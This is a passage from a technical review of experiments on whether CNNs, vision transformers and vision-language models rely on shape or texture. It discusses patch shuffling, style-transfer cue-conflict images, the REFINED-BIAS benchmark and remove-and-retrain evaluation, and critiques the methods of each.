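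Training made a large difference. On the 6 by 6 shuffle, the modern recipe raised the score of the same ResNet-50 architecture from 28% to 62%, and CLIP came within one percentage point of people. ConvNeXtV2 scored 65%, or 75% under the more lenient rule that accepts the most probable category, so a CNN can also come close to people.

Texture matters more when the categories are finer. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the standard ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy under the bilateral filter and 24% under the 6 by 6 shuffle. Many ImageNet classes are dog breeds, and a network that only has to classify an image as "dog" can do so without the texture of the fur. The 16-category pictures were also unusually easy, which may explain some of the difference.

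### Grid lines and training recipes

To measure how much the new edges reduce accuracy, Burgert and colleagues shuffled each image, cut out a strip 2 pixels wide along every tile border, and laid these strips over the original image. The resulting image has the grid lines of a shuffled image, but everything else is in its original place. Retained accuracy is again in percent.

| Network | Grid | Lines only | Full shuffle |
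|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 4 by 4 | 81 | 55 |
| | 8 by 8 | 54 | 7 |
| ResNet-50, modern | 4 by 4 | 87 | 84 |
| | 8 by 8 | 55 | 34 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 4 by 4 | 96 | 86 |
| | 8 by 8 | 91 | 35 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that grid lines alone don't explain the results, since the full shuffle always lowered scores more. But on the 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone lowered the standard ResNet-50's score by 46 percentage points, half as much as the full shuffle did. The drop from the lines was about two-thirds as large as the drop from the full shuffle for the modern ResNet-50, and only about one-seventh as large for ConvNeXtV2. A low score on shuffled images can therefore partly reflect sensitivity to straight lines, and how much it does varies from network to network.

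The control may exaggerate the effect. Each strip can create three edges, one on each side and one down the middle, where a shuffled image has only one. The strips also interrupt the object's contours. Jiang and colleagues warp the image smoothly, which disturbs shape without creating tile borders.

Training can make a network familiar with such lines. Burgert and colleagues warn that some training augmentations resemble their tests, such as Cutout, which covers part of each training picture with a blank square. Another augmentation, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, which creates the same kind of border as patch shuffle.

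The training settings in Burgert and colleagues' appendix suggest that CutMix matters. Of the eight CNNs, the four trained with CutMix kept between 44% and 65% of their accuracy on the 6 by 6 shuffle, while the four trained without it kept between 22% and 42%. The training recipes also differ in many other ways, such as length, so this doesn't prove that CutMix caused the difference. A modern network's high score could come from a broader use of cues, as Burgert and colleagues suggest, or from training on images with pasted patches. Training the same network with and without CutMix would help to separate the two explanations.

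### Everyday photographs, medical images and satellite pictures

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on 15 datasets, five from each of three domains, with only random cropping and flipping as augmentation. The scores are corrected for chance.

On everyday photographs, including collections of flowers and pets, patch shuffling hurt performance the most, especially with small tiles. Bilateral filtering and conversion to gray had only minor effects on these networks.

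Color was the most important cue in medical images. Converting the images to gray caused a large drop in accuracy on most of the datasets, which include stained tissue, blood cells and skin lesions. The exception was a collection of chest X-rays that were already gray. The conversion doesn't change these images, so any drop in accuracy on them would have revealed a mistake in the software.

Models relied most on texture when classifying satellite and aerial pictures. Bilateral filtering and removing color both caused substantial drops on all five datasets, while shuffling did less harm than on everyday photographs. The smaller effect of shuffling makes sense for classes such as farmland, which look much the same when their patches are rearranged. But "texture" is harder to define at this scale. A house seen from above may be only a few pixels wide, so a filter that smooths a cat's fur in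 a close-up can erase whole roofs from a residential area.

The comparison is also confounded by differences in training, because most of the networks for everyday photographs had been pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks were trained from scratch. Burgert and colleagues therefore tested the missing combinations of image type and training. Networks trained from scratch on everyday photographs were more sensitive to the loss of texture and color than the pretrained ones. Pretraining the satellite networks reduced the damage from losing texture or color by as much as 20%. The broad pattern remained, but matching the training narrowed the gap between the domains.

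Some of the medical results come from weak networks. The one for retinal images had an average per-class accuracy of only 44%, so its finding that texture hardly matters is weak evidence of how a good classifier would work. The other results mostly held up when the researchers switched to patch rotation, Gaussian blur and shuffled color channels. Rotating patches did noticeably less damage than shuffling them on skin lesions and blood cells, perhaps because neither has a right way up.

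### Why small patches can be enough

BagNet classifies images from small patches without using their positions, and its accuracy seems to contradict the results for shuffled images. Brendel and Bethge measured its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's top five predictions, as 80.5% with patches 17 pixels wide, about the same as AlexNet, and 87.6% with patches 33 pixels wide. If patches this small carry so much information, it is odd that shuffling tiles 37 pixels wide removes most of a ResNet-50's accuracy.

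Part of the answer is that the models differ in design. BagNet can only use small patches, so it had to learn to classify images from them. A ResNet-50 can combine distant parts of an image, so it may have learned features that need several parts in the right arrangement. As with a retraining test, BagNet's accuracy shows that the patches contain the information, but not that another network uses it.

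The other part is geometric: BagNet's patches overlap and can start almost anywhere in the image, while a shuffle cuts along fixed lines, so it cuts through most of them. Along each direction, a 33-pixel patch fits inside a 37-pixel tile in only 5 positions. With six tiles, that makes 30 uncut positions out of a possible 192, or 16%. A patch must be uncut in both directions, so only about 2% of patches (16% of 16%) stay whole. The table repeats this calculation for other grids, next to the retained accuracy of the standard ResNet-50.

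| Grid | Tile width (pixels) | 33-pixel patches left uncut | 17-pixel patches left uncut | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 112 | 69% | 85% | 92% |
| 3 by 3 | 74 | 43% | 70% | 83% |
| 4 by 4 | 56 | 25% | 59% | 55% |
| 6 by 6 | 37 | 2% | 37% | 28% |
| 8 by 8 | 28 | 0% | 21% | 7% |

The 6 by 6 shuffle destroys nearly all the patches that BagNet showed to be sufficient, and replaces many of them with patches that contain a false edge. Even a network that does not use global shape could do badly on it. A low score is therefore compatible with reliance on small pieces of the image, if those pieces are things like eyes, beaks and wheel rims that a cut can ruin. It is much harder to reconcile with reliance on a fine texture like fur, which looks the same on either side of a cut.

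Scrambling an image without damaging its local features is difficult, so Brendel and Bethge used texture synthesis instead of shuffling tiles. This method generates a new image in which a network's internal features occur about as often as in the original, but in different places. VGG-16 correctly classified 90.1% of the original photographs and 79.4% of the scrambled versions, many of which people found hard to recognize. The method doesn't work for ResNets, so there is no comparable figure for ResNet-50.

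Patches can also be shuffled without damaging the picture. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 tiles that form one object in one order and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same tiles, so they differ only in arrangement. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both objects correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about 1% of the time.

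The three BagNets scored between 1% and 6%, although they classify 41% to 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly on their first guess. ResNet-50 scored 17%. A ViT trained on labeled photographs scored 24%, while one trained on images and captions (SigLIP) scored 78%, although the two have almost the same ImageNet accuracy. The best networks scored nearly as well as people. Evidently, ImageNet accuracy doesn't show how well a network uses global arrangement.

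These scores are all multiples of 1/72, so they probably come from only 72 pairs, with each pair worth 1.4 percentage points. The pictures also imitate paintings in black on a gray background, so a network trained on photographs may fail because it doesn't recognize painted animals, regardless of how it uses their arrangement.

### Vision transformers and their own patches

Shuffling is a different kind of test for a vision transformer because the network first cuts every image into patches. Attention by itself ignores the order of the patches. The network gets information about where a patch came from only through a positional encoding, a set of numbers that marks each location. Without this encoding, rearranging the network's own patches would not change its output.

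In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) shuffled ImageNet pictures with grids of various sizes and found that DeiT models kept more of their accuracy than comparable CNNs. The transformers' accuracy peaked with a 14 by 14 shuffling grid, which matches their own patch grid, even though its tiles are far smaller than those of a 6 by 6 grid. At that size the tile borders line up with the patch borders, so each patch stays intact and only its position is wrong. A version without positional encoding tolerated shuffling even better. Naseer and colleagues conclude that these models make limited use of an image's global structure.

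A CNN has no such grid, and its filters slide across every border. The 14 by 14 shuffle therefore exposes a CNN's filters to false edges but leaves each of the transformer's patches intact, so a comparison at this size favors the transformer. Burgert and colleagues' 6 by 6 grid is fairer because its borders run through about half of the transformer's patches. On that grid, the ViT did about as well as the ResNet-50 with modern training (64% and 62%), although DeiT and Swin kept more than 70%. Since transformers usually train with heavy augmentation, some of the advantage that Naseer and colleagues observed may come from training rather than architecture.

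In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a ViT only on images cut into tiles and shuffled, with each of the network's own patches kept whole. It correctly labeled 79.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, only about 5 percentage points fewer than a normally trained ViT. On cartoons, paintings and other renditions of the same classes, its accuracy was 17 points below the normal ViT's, a drop of nearly half. The content of small patches is nearly enough to classify photographs, but a cartoon changes that content and preserves mainly the arrangement, which this network could not learn from shuffled images.

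Qin and colleagues also tried to reduce this reliance. During training, they added pictures with rotated tiles and had the network learn to assign every class the same probability for them. Accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.2% on ordinary photographs, from 50.8% to 52.4% on pictures with noise, blur and similar damage, and from 20.3% to 21.4% on renditions. These small gains suggest that the network had been relying too heavily on patch content.

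## Style transfer and images with conflicting cues

The cue-conflict test is the other common way to separate shape from texture. Most of its images, such as the cat with elephant skin, are made with neural style transfer, and the way that technique works causes several of the test's weaknesses.

### How style transfer repaints a picture

Style transfer combines a content picture (the cat) with a style picture (the elephant skin). Software runs both through a pretrained CNN, then adjusts the pixels of a third picture until it produces the desired responses in the network. In the original version, published by Gatys, Ecker and Bethge in 2016, a deep layer's responses to the third picture must match its responses to the content picture at each position. These responses record roughly what the picture shows and where.

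The match with the style picture is looser. It concerns only which responses occur together, which the software measures with a Gram matrix for each of several layers:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

Here $F_{ik}$ is the response of channel $i$ at position $k$. Suppose one channel responds to gray and another to wrinkles, and their responses at three positions are (2, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 1). The entry for this pair is 2 × 3 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1, or 7. If the wrinkles were somewhere else, with responses (0, 3, 1), the entry would be 1. Shuffling the positions of both channels in the same way changes nothing, because the sum runs over all of them. The software then minimizes a weighted sum of the two mismatches:

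$$L = \alpha L_{\text{content}} + \beta L_{\text{style}}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives more elephant and less cat.

The Gram matrix doesn't record location, so the elephant skin spreads over the background as well as the cat. The matrix also includes anything a channel can detect. Channels in deeper layers respond to larger pieces of the image, such as an eye or the neck of a bottle, so small shapes can count as style.

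### The test and its first results

Geirhos and colleagues started with ten photographs of objects on white backgrounds and three texture pictures for each of 16 everyday categories. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, while the textures for manufactured objects showed many copies of the same object, such as bottles side by side. The researchers kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then made five combined pictures for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. The score excludes the 80 pictures whose shape and texture categories are the same.

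The networks had also done much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings. But a network trained on photographs might fail on drawings just because it wasn't trained on any. Style transfer produces images that are statistically closer to photographs.

Ten people saw each picture briefly and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match either cue. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A ResNet-101 trained on the Open Images photo collection had a texture bias similar to that of its ImageNet-trained counterpart.

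### Training on stylized pictures

To find out whether a CNN could learn to use shape instead, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by converting every ImageNet image to the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. They used a different, faster style-transfer method from the one used for the test images, so that a network couldn't do well on the test just by learning the quirks of one method. Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%.

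The table gives top-5 accuracy in percent. BagNet-9 is the version of BagNet limited to patches 9 pixels wide.

| Network and training images | Tested on ImageNet | Tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 92.9 | 16.4 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 82.6 | 79.0 |
| BagNet-9, ImageNet | 70.0 | 1.4 |
| BagNet-9, Stylized-ImageNet | 10.9 | 10.0 |

BagNet-9 does badly on stylized pictures even after training on them, so stylization evidently removes most of the information in small patches. ResNet-50 can learn to classify the same pictures quite well. Training it on stylized pictures also prepares it for ordinary photographs much better than training on ordinary photographs prepares it for stylized pictures.

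The evidence is weaker for the other claim in the paper's title, that more shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. Training on stylized pictures alone lowered ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 60.2%. The network that beat the ordinary one, with 76.7%, was trained on both stylized and original pictures and then again on ImageNet alone. Kim and colleagues later ran the cue-conflict test on that network and measured a shape bias of 22.9%, compared with 22.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A lasting preference for shape is therefore unlikely to explain its higher accuracy.

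A stronger shape bias did not always make a network more robust. On a benchmark of 15 kinds of image damage, where a lower error score is better, the ordinary network scored 76.7, and the network trained only on stylized pictures, which had the strongest shape bias, scored 77.3. Training on both ordinary and stylized pictures gave 69.3. On most of a separate set of distortions, the network trained only on stylized pictures did better than the ordinary one.

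### Augmentation without paintings

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used ordinary augmentation to get much of the same effect as repainting images with style transfer. They first suspected the standard random crop, which can cover as little as 8% of a picture and so may show an animal's fur but not its outline. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

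They then trained ResNet-50 networks with more and more changes to the training images. Each row of the table adds to the changes in the row above, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Color distortion | 15.3 | 44.2 | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| Blur and noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
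| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| Distortions on 75% of pictures, not 50% | 33.3 | 27.1 | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| Training three times as long | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

The last network gave more than three times as many shape answers as the first, so its higher shape bias isn't just the result of giving fewer texture answers. It also recognized more sketches (30.5% against 22.4%), but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 5.5 points lower.

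Other changes had less effect on shape bias. Replacing convolution with a local form of attention left it at about the same level (20.2% against 23.2%). A network trained without labels using SimCLR reached 37.0%, but one trained with labels and the same augmentation reached 40.4%, so the augmentation probably raised shape bias, rather than the absence of labels.

Hermann and colleagues also tested whether CNNs find shape harder to learn. They used Navon figures, which are large letters made of many copies of a small letter, and trained networks to name either the large letter or the small one. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones. Networks with a texture bias also contain shape information. A linear classifier using the output of the last convolutional layer of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet could identify the shape category of cue-conflict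 images 77.9% of the time and the texture category 65.6% of the time. Later layers lost some of the shape information.

### Texture in the background

In a typical cue-conflict image, the texture covers the whole picture and the object covers part of it. Burgert and colleagues argue that because a CNN adds up evidence from all positions, this gives the texture class an advantage whether or not the network is biased toward texture.

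Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, measured this advantage. They used an ordinary ResNet-50 and the original test images, and changed only the images.

| Change to the pictures | Shape bias (%) | Answers that match either cue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 65.8 |
| Background replaced with a landscape | 55.2 | 58.8 |
| Background made white | 66.3 | 66.3 |
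| White background, object at half size | 87.7 | 57.1 |

A white background turned the network's strong texture bias into a shape bias. But besides removing the surrounding texture, it gives the object a crisp outline. The landscape background is a useful check because it also removes that texture but makes the outline less obvious. The network still chose shape slightly more often than texture. Shrinking the object is harder to interpret. Wolff and Wolff argue that halving its width leaves a quarter of the texture but half of the outline. However, shrinking also makes the texture finer, and the network may not recognize elephant skin at that scale.

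Not every test with a plain background gives this result. Geirhos and colleagues filled object silhouettes with texture on a white background, and their CNNs still favored texture, though less strongly. Wolff and Wolff point out that a filled silhouette lacks the contours inside the object, such as a cat's eyes or the edge of a leg, which style transfer partly preserves. So the original 22% clearly overstates how strongly ResNet-50 prefers texture on the object itself, but the corrected figure depends on how much of the object's shape the test images preserve.

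### Shapes inside the texture, and other objections

The texture cue can also contain shape information. Burgert and colleagues give the example of a boat painted with "chair" texture in which pieces of chairs are visible, so a network that answers "chair" may have recognized the shape of a chair leg. Kim and colleagues compared networks' accuracy on each class of cue-conflict image with their accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the shape cue was related to accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so it seems to measure local contours more than overall outline. Accuracy on the texture cue was also related to these shape measures, which it shouldn't be if the cues were separate.

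People often can't identify the texture in images with conflicting cues. In one of the original control experiments, participants were told to ignore the shape and name the texture. According to Hermann and colleagues, they were correct only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In a study by Kim and colleagues, people saw examples of each class before naming both cues in each picture. They correctly identified 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures. People's 96% shape bias may therefore be partly due to difficulty recognizing the textures.

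Participants in the original study also answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the objects. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the icons led people to look for a matching outline. They used written names in their own experiment but didn't measure how much the icons matter. The effect would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between people and networks, but it could account for a few points.

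The shape-bias ratio does not measure how well a network recognizes either cue. In a hypothetical example from Kim and colleagues, a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that gets 80% and 20% right. Hermann and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 whose features came from learning to tell how far a picture had been rotated. Its shape bias was 32.3%, about ten points higher than that of a normally trained one, because it gave fewer texture answers (29.8% against 48.2%). Its share of shape answers was almost the same (14.2% against 13.5%).

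The last objection is that the test allows only 16 categories, while an ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 classes. If a network's top answers are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and "rabbit" isn't on the list, the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues found that, with all labels allowed, CNNs named the right shape for an average of 4% of the images and the right texture for 21%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. The test can therefore make networks look much better at recognizing these pictures than they are. However, the restriction doesn't always change shape bias much. ResNet-50's was 19.4% with all the labels and 22.2% with the short list.

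### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, that avoids style transfer. They chose ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten that people recognize mainly by surface, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. They collected 300 photographs for each category, or 6,000 in total.

To make a shape picture, software finds the object, blurs its interior to remove surface detail, and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture picture, it cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object, avoiding the outline, and rearranges them to fill the image. The researchers then removed bad pictures by hand, though their findings were similar without this step.

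Sixty-six people viewed the pictures, and 22 others viewed the older cue-conflict images. Fleiss' kappa measures their agreement. It is 1 if everyone gives the same answers and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance.

| Pictures | Accuracy, shape | Accuracy, texture | Agreement, shape | Agreement, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFINED-BIAS | 99% | 87% | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Cue-conflict | 78% | 42% | 0.73 | 0.29 |

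The new pictures are clearer, partly because the researchers chose categories and pictures that people could recognize and included only one cue to name in each picture.

The score uses all 1,000 labels. For each picture, it takes the position of the correct label in the network's ranking and computes one divided by that position. The average over $N$ shape pictures is the network's shape sensitivity:

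$$\text{shape sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_n}$$

If the correct label comes first, second and hundredth on three pictures, shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Ordinary accuracy would be 0.33 because it counts only first-place labels. Texture sensitivity is calculated the same way, and shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. Reporting both sensitivities solves the problem of 8% against 2%, which remains if only the preference score is reported.

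BagNets provide a good check because their design prevents them from using whole outlines. BagNet-9 had a shape sensitivity of 0.05 and a texture sensitivity of 0.72. An ordinary ResNet-50 had nearly equal sensitivities, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, although it shows a strong texture bias on the older test.

### Where the two tests disagree about training

Kim and colleagues then compared a standard ResNet-50 with 31 others that differed only in how they were trained. For each group of models, they wrote down the change they expected and checked whether each test found a statistically significant change.

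| Training method | Networks | Expected shift | Cue-conflict | REFINED-BIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing or masking pictures | 8 | Shape | Texture | Shape |
| Distorting texture | 5 | Shape | Shape | Shape |
| Pictures with misleading textures | 3 | Shape | None | Shape |
| Contrastive learning (matching altered copies of a picture) | 3 | Shape | None | Shape |
| Adversarial training | 12 | None | Shape | None |

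The two tests' results differ most for adversarially trained networks. On the older test, the most strongly trained of these had a shape bias of 74%, which would make it far more human-like than the ordinary network, at 22%. On the new pictures, both its shape sensitivity (0.43 against 0.56) and its texture sensitivity (0.50 against 0.57) were lower than the ordinary network's. It seems to have become worse at recognizing textures in stylized images without becoming better at recognizing shapes.

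Reducing the numerical precision of a network's weights from 32 bits to as few as 2 gave a similar result. As the networks got less accurate, their shape bias on the older test rose, while both sensitivities on REFINED-BIAS fell.

The two tests also lead to different conclusions about how shape bias relates to accuracy. On the older test, more accurate networks had less shape bias when only the training differed, but more when only the architecture differed. On REFINED-BIAS, more accurate networks had a stronger shape preference in both comparisons. Among the ResNet-50 networks, the most accurate tended to be highly sensitive to both cues.

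The weak point of this comparison is that some of the expected shifts are debatable. Kim and colleagues treat agreement with these shifts as evidence that a test is correct, and by that standard they also reject the suppression test of Burgert and colleagues. But Kihara and colleagues, for instance, suspected that adversarial training does reduce reliance on fine texture. The results also depend heavily on the choice of categories. When Kim and colleagues used categories without a distinctive shape or surface, the shift from misleading textures was no longer significant (p = 0.92), while the effect of adversarial training became significant (p = 0.006).

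The preference score can still mislead in the same way as the old ratio. SimCLR, a contrastive method, raised shape sensitivity only from 0.56 to 0.59 but lowered texture sensitivity from 0.57 to 0.43, so most of its apparent shift toward shape comes from the drop in texture sensitivity.

REFINED-BIAS puts shape and texture cues in separate pictures, so it tests how well a network recognizes each cue alone. This is closer to the sufficiency tests described earlier than to a test of preference. A network could score equally on both cues and still follow texture whenever the two conflicted.

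### Are CNNs inherently biased toward texture?

Burgert and colleagues say no, because in their suppression tests, reliance on a cue depended on training and on the type of image.

Kayyam disagrees and argues that the bias comes from convolution itself. Small filters respond to local patterns, and pooling, which merges the responses of neighboring positions, discards the exact layout that defines a global shape. On this view, augmentation changes a network's behavior but not the mechanism behind the bias, so the bias can return when the images change.

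Kayyam's experiment uses pictures 28 pixels wide. Each of the 5,000 training pictures contains either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, so a network can solve the task using shape or texture alone. The objects vary in size and position, and the background is plain, to avoid the problem with the original test. Kayyam trained small networks from scratch, without augmentation, and repeated each run ten times. The test pictures included dotted squares and striped circles, textures without a shape, and shapes without a texture.

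All the networks were almost perfect when the cues agreed, but their predictions followed the texture when the cues conflicted. Accuracy was also higher with texture alone than with shape alone, so the suppression test and the conflict test both indicated reliance on texture. A CNN modified to have fewer units active at the same time used shape more, but this advantage disappeared on textured versions of MNIST and FashionMNIST, two standard datasets of small images.

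A strength of the experiment is that texture and shape both predict the label perfectly. In ImageNet, nobody knows exactly how informative each cue is, so a preference for texture could simply reflect texture being more predictive. This experiment rules out that explanation, though its data could still favor texture in other ways. The result is good evidence that small networks can come to rely on texture when shape would have worked equally well.

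The comparison is much weaker evidence that convolution is the cause. It included a plain dense network, which has no filters or pooling, and texture alone beat shape alone there too. The two cues also differ in how easy they are to detect. A circle 14 pixels wide, laid over a square of the same width, differs from it only at the corners, in about 42 of the square's 196 pixels, while the textures can differ across the whole object. An experiment by Wolff and Wolff suggests that this matters. They trained ResNet-18 networks on pictures that each contained two simple features, such as a colored circle and a plus sign, and then tested them on new pairings. The networks relied on whichever feature had more pixels. When the researchers swapped the large and small features, this bias reversed, and they found no general bias toward shape, texture or color.

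Small pictures are also a poor test of global shape. The 28-pixel picture would fit inside one of BagNet's 33-pixel patches, so even a network restricted to local information could process the entire circle at once. The experiment therefore can't show whether a ResNet-50 combines the distant parts of an elephant in a 224-pixel photograph.

Large pretrained networks also differ in their number of classes and their use of augmentation. A network trained on two classes can stop learning once it has found one cue that works, while a network trained on 1,000 classes needs more cues because many of the classes share a texture or an outline. Augmentation, which Kayyam deliberately left out, raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2% in experiments by Hermann and colleagues, with no change in architecture. Their Navon results show that a CNN can learn global shape when the labels require it,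 which is compatible with Kayyam's finding that a small CNN may not learn it otherwise.

Despite their contrasting titles, both sides give global shape a modest role in ordinary CNNs. The abstract of Kayyam's paper, *Position*, attributes most evidence of shape bias to "local fragments" rather than an object's overall structure, and Burgert and colleagues found that CNNs depend on local shape. They disagree on whether fine texture or local contours matter more, and on whether training can fix the problem. On the second question, the evidence from larger networks favors Burgert and colleagues, since the same architecture can have a strong texture bias or a clear shape bias depending on its training.

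### Vision-language models

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2025) used the original cue-conflict images to test more than 20 vision-language models, including GPT-4V and others that newer models have since replaced. In one task, the model chose from a list of the 16 categories. In the other, it wrote a short description, which software matched to a category.

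Shape bias in the first task ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, far above ResNet-50's 22% and well below the 96% for people. CLIP, which processes the images in many of these models, scores about 60% on its own, so the image network probably accounts for much of the difference from ResNet-50. Across 11 models, the complete model's shape bias ranged from 9.5 points below to 7.4 points above that of its own image network.

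The final choice between shape and texture seems to happen in the language model. The image network passes on information about both, but the three models that the researchers could examine in detail assigned nearly all their confidence to a single answer. In one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the top two answers for only 17.7% of the images.

The wording of a prompt can influence whether a model relies on shape or texture. Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to identify one or the other, and also had a language model search for more effective prompts. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, while the share of answers that matched either cue stayed above 80%. Prompts for texture usually had more effect than prompts for shape, perhaps because the models already leaned toward shape. The ends of the range somewhat overstate how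 much prompts can change the bias, because the search used the test images. Instructions also only partly steer people, who still had a shape bias of about 70% when told to ignore shape.

Prompts had less effect in a second conflict test, which used images that combined the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another. With a neutral prompt, InternVL-Chat 1.1 followed the low frequencies in 34.5% of the answers that matched either picture. The most effective prompts lowered this share only to 32.9% and raised it only to 38.6%. Changing the image can have a much larger effect than changing the prompt, as the effect of blur on CLIP's shape bias showed.

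## Telling reliance from fragility under unfamiliar images

A network can lose accuracy on transformed images because a cue it needs is gone (reliance) or because the images look unlike anything in its training set (fragility). Both probably contribute to most of the accuracy drops described so far.

A hypothetical example shows why reliance and fragility are hard to separate. A classifier trained on color photographs of 20 bird species correctly classifies 90% of ordinary test photographs but only 60% of gray ones. A second network of the same design, trained from scratch on gray photographs, correctly classifies 84% of the gray ones. Training on gray photographs therefore recovers 24 of the 30 percentage points that the original classifier lost.

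The other six points are the easy part. If 84% is about the best such a network can do without color, then the original must have used color to reach 90%, so at least six points reflect reliance. (A badly tuned training run would inflate this figure.)

The 24-point difference could come from fragility or reliance. The original network may recognize goldfinches by their black caps and wings, which are just as visible in gray, but fail because its filters respond oddly when all three color channels are equal. That would be fragility, and the second network would have learned the same markings without this problem. Or the original may rely on the yellow feathers and fail because the yellow is gone, while the second network had no yellow to learn from and learned the markings instead. Both explanations fit the results of 90%, 60% and 84%, so retraining can't distinguish between them.

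### Remove and retrain

The main argument for retraining comes from research on heatmaps. A common way to check a heatmap is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that the network has never seen images full of deleted pixels, so its accuracy might fall whichever pixels are missing. Their alternative, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), deletes the highest-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, then trains new networks on the altered training images.

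"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" measured the size of the problem by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture with the average color. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Retraining recovered about 63 of the 76 points lost, which suggests that most of the drop came from the pictures being unfamiliar rather than from missing information. Three common heatmap methods seemed to find important pixels when the network stayed fixed, but they did no better than random deletion under ROAR, which retrains the network after the pixels are removed.

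Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the heatmap. They argue that if accuracy still falls after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have contained the same information.

A toy dataset in the same paper shows how much retraining can change the result. Each example has 16 numbers, of which only four contain a signal about the label, and a much larger disturbance affects all 16. When the researchers deleted the 12 numbers without a signal, a fixed linear model quickly lost accuracy, while retrained models lost none. Hooker and colleagues treat the fixed model's loss as a false alarm, which is correct if the aim is to find out which numbers are informative. But the fixed model may have relied on the deleted numbers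 to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. The retrained models could do this with the remaining four. Retraining can therefore hide real reliance as well as remove fragility.

### What the mask gives away

Retraining also lets a network learn from the deletions themselves. If a heatmap picks out a horse, for example, deleting those pixels leaves a horse-shaped hole. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) gave a ResNet-18 only the masks marking the pixels that a heatmap method selected for deletion. It classified CIFAR-10 pictures with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures.

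Rong and colleagues propose filling the holes less conspicuously. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbors, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbors and 1/12 for the diagonal ones, plus a little noise. Where neighboring pixels are also missing, the software solves for all of them together. With a single fill color, tests on fixed and retrained networks ranked eight heatmap methods very differently (rank correlations of 0.15 and 0.09, depending on whether the most or least important pixels were removed first). With the new filling, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.94, so they consider retraining unnecessary. That conclusion applies only to rankings, and the size of a fixed network's accuracy drop may still partly reflect fragility.

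Unlike converting a whole picture to gray, using segmentation software to blur only a bird would leave a sharp border around the blurred region. A network retrained on such pictures could learn the bird's outline from that border.

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, raise the different objection that blurring a heatmap can improve its ROAR score, even though blurring can't add information about the network. Blurring the heatmaps before using them to delete pixels improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with the method of Rong and colleagues, probably because a blurred heatmap deletes compact areas instead of scattered pixels. Even when the number of deleted pixels is the same, their arrangement appears to greatly affect how much information is lost. When Song and colleagues deleted 90% of each bird photograph at random, without a heatmap,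 and retrained, accuracy was 62% if the deleted pixels were scattered and 5% if they formed one rectangle.

### Crossword puzzles and mazes

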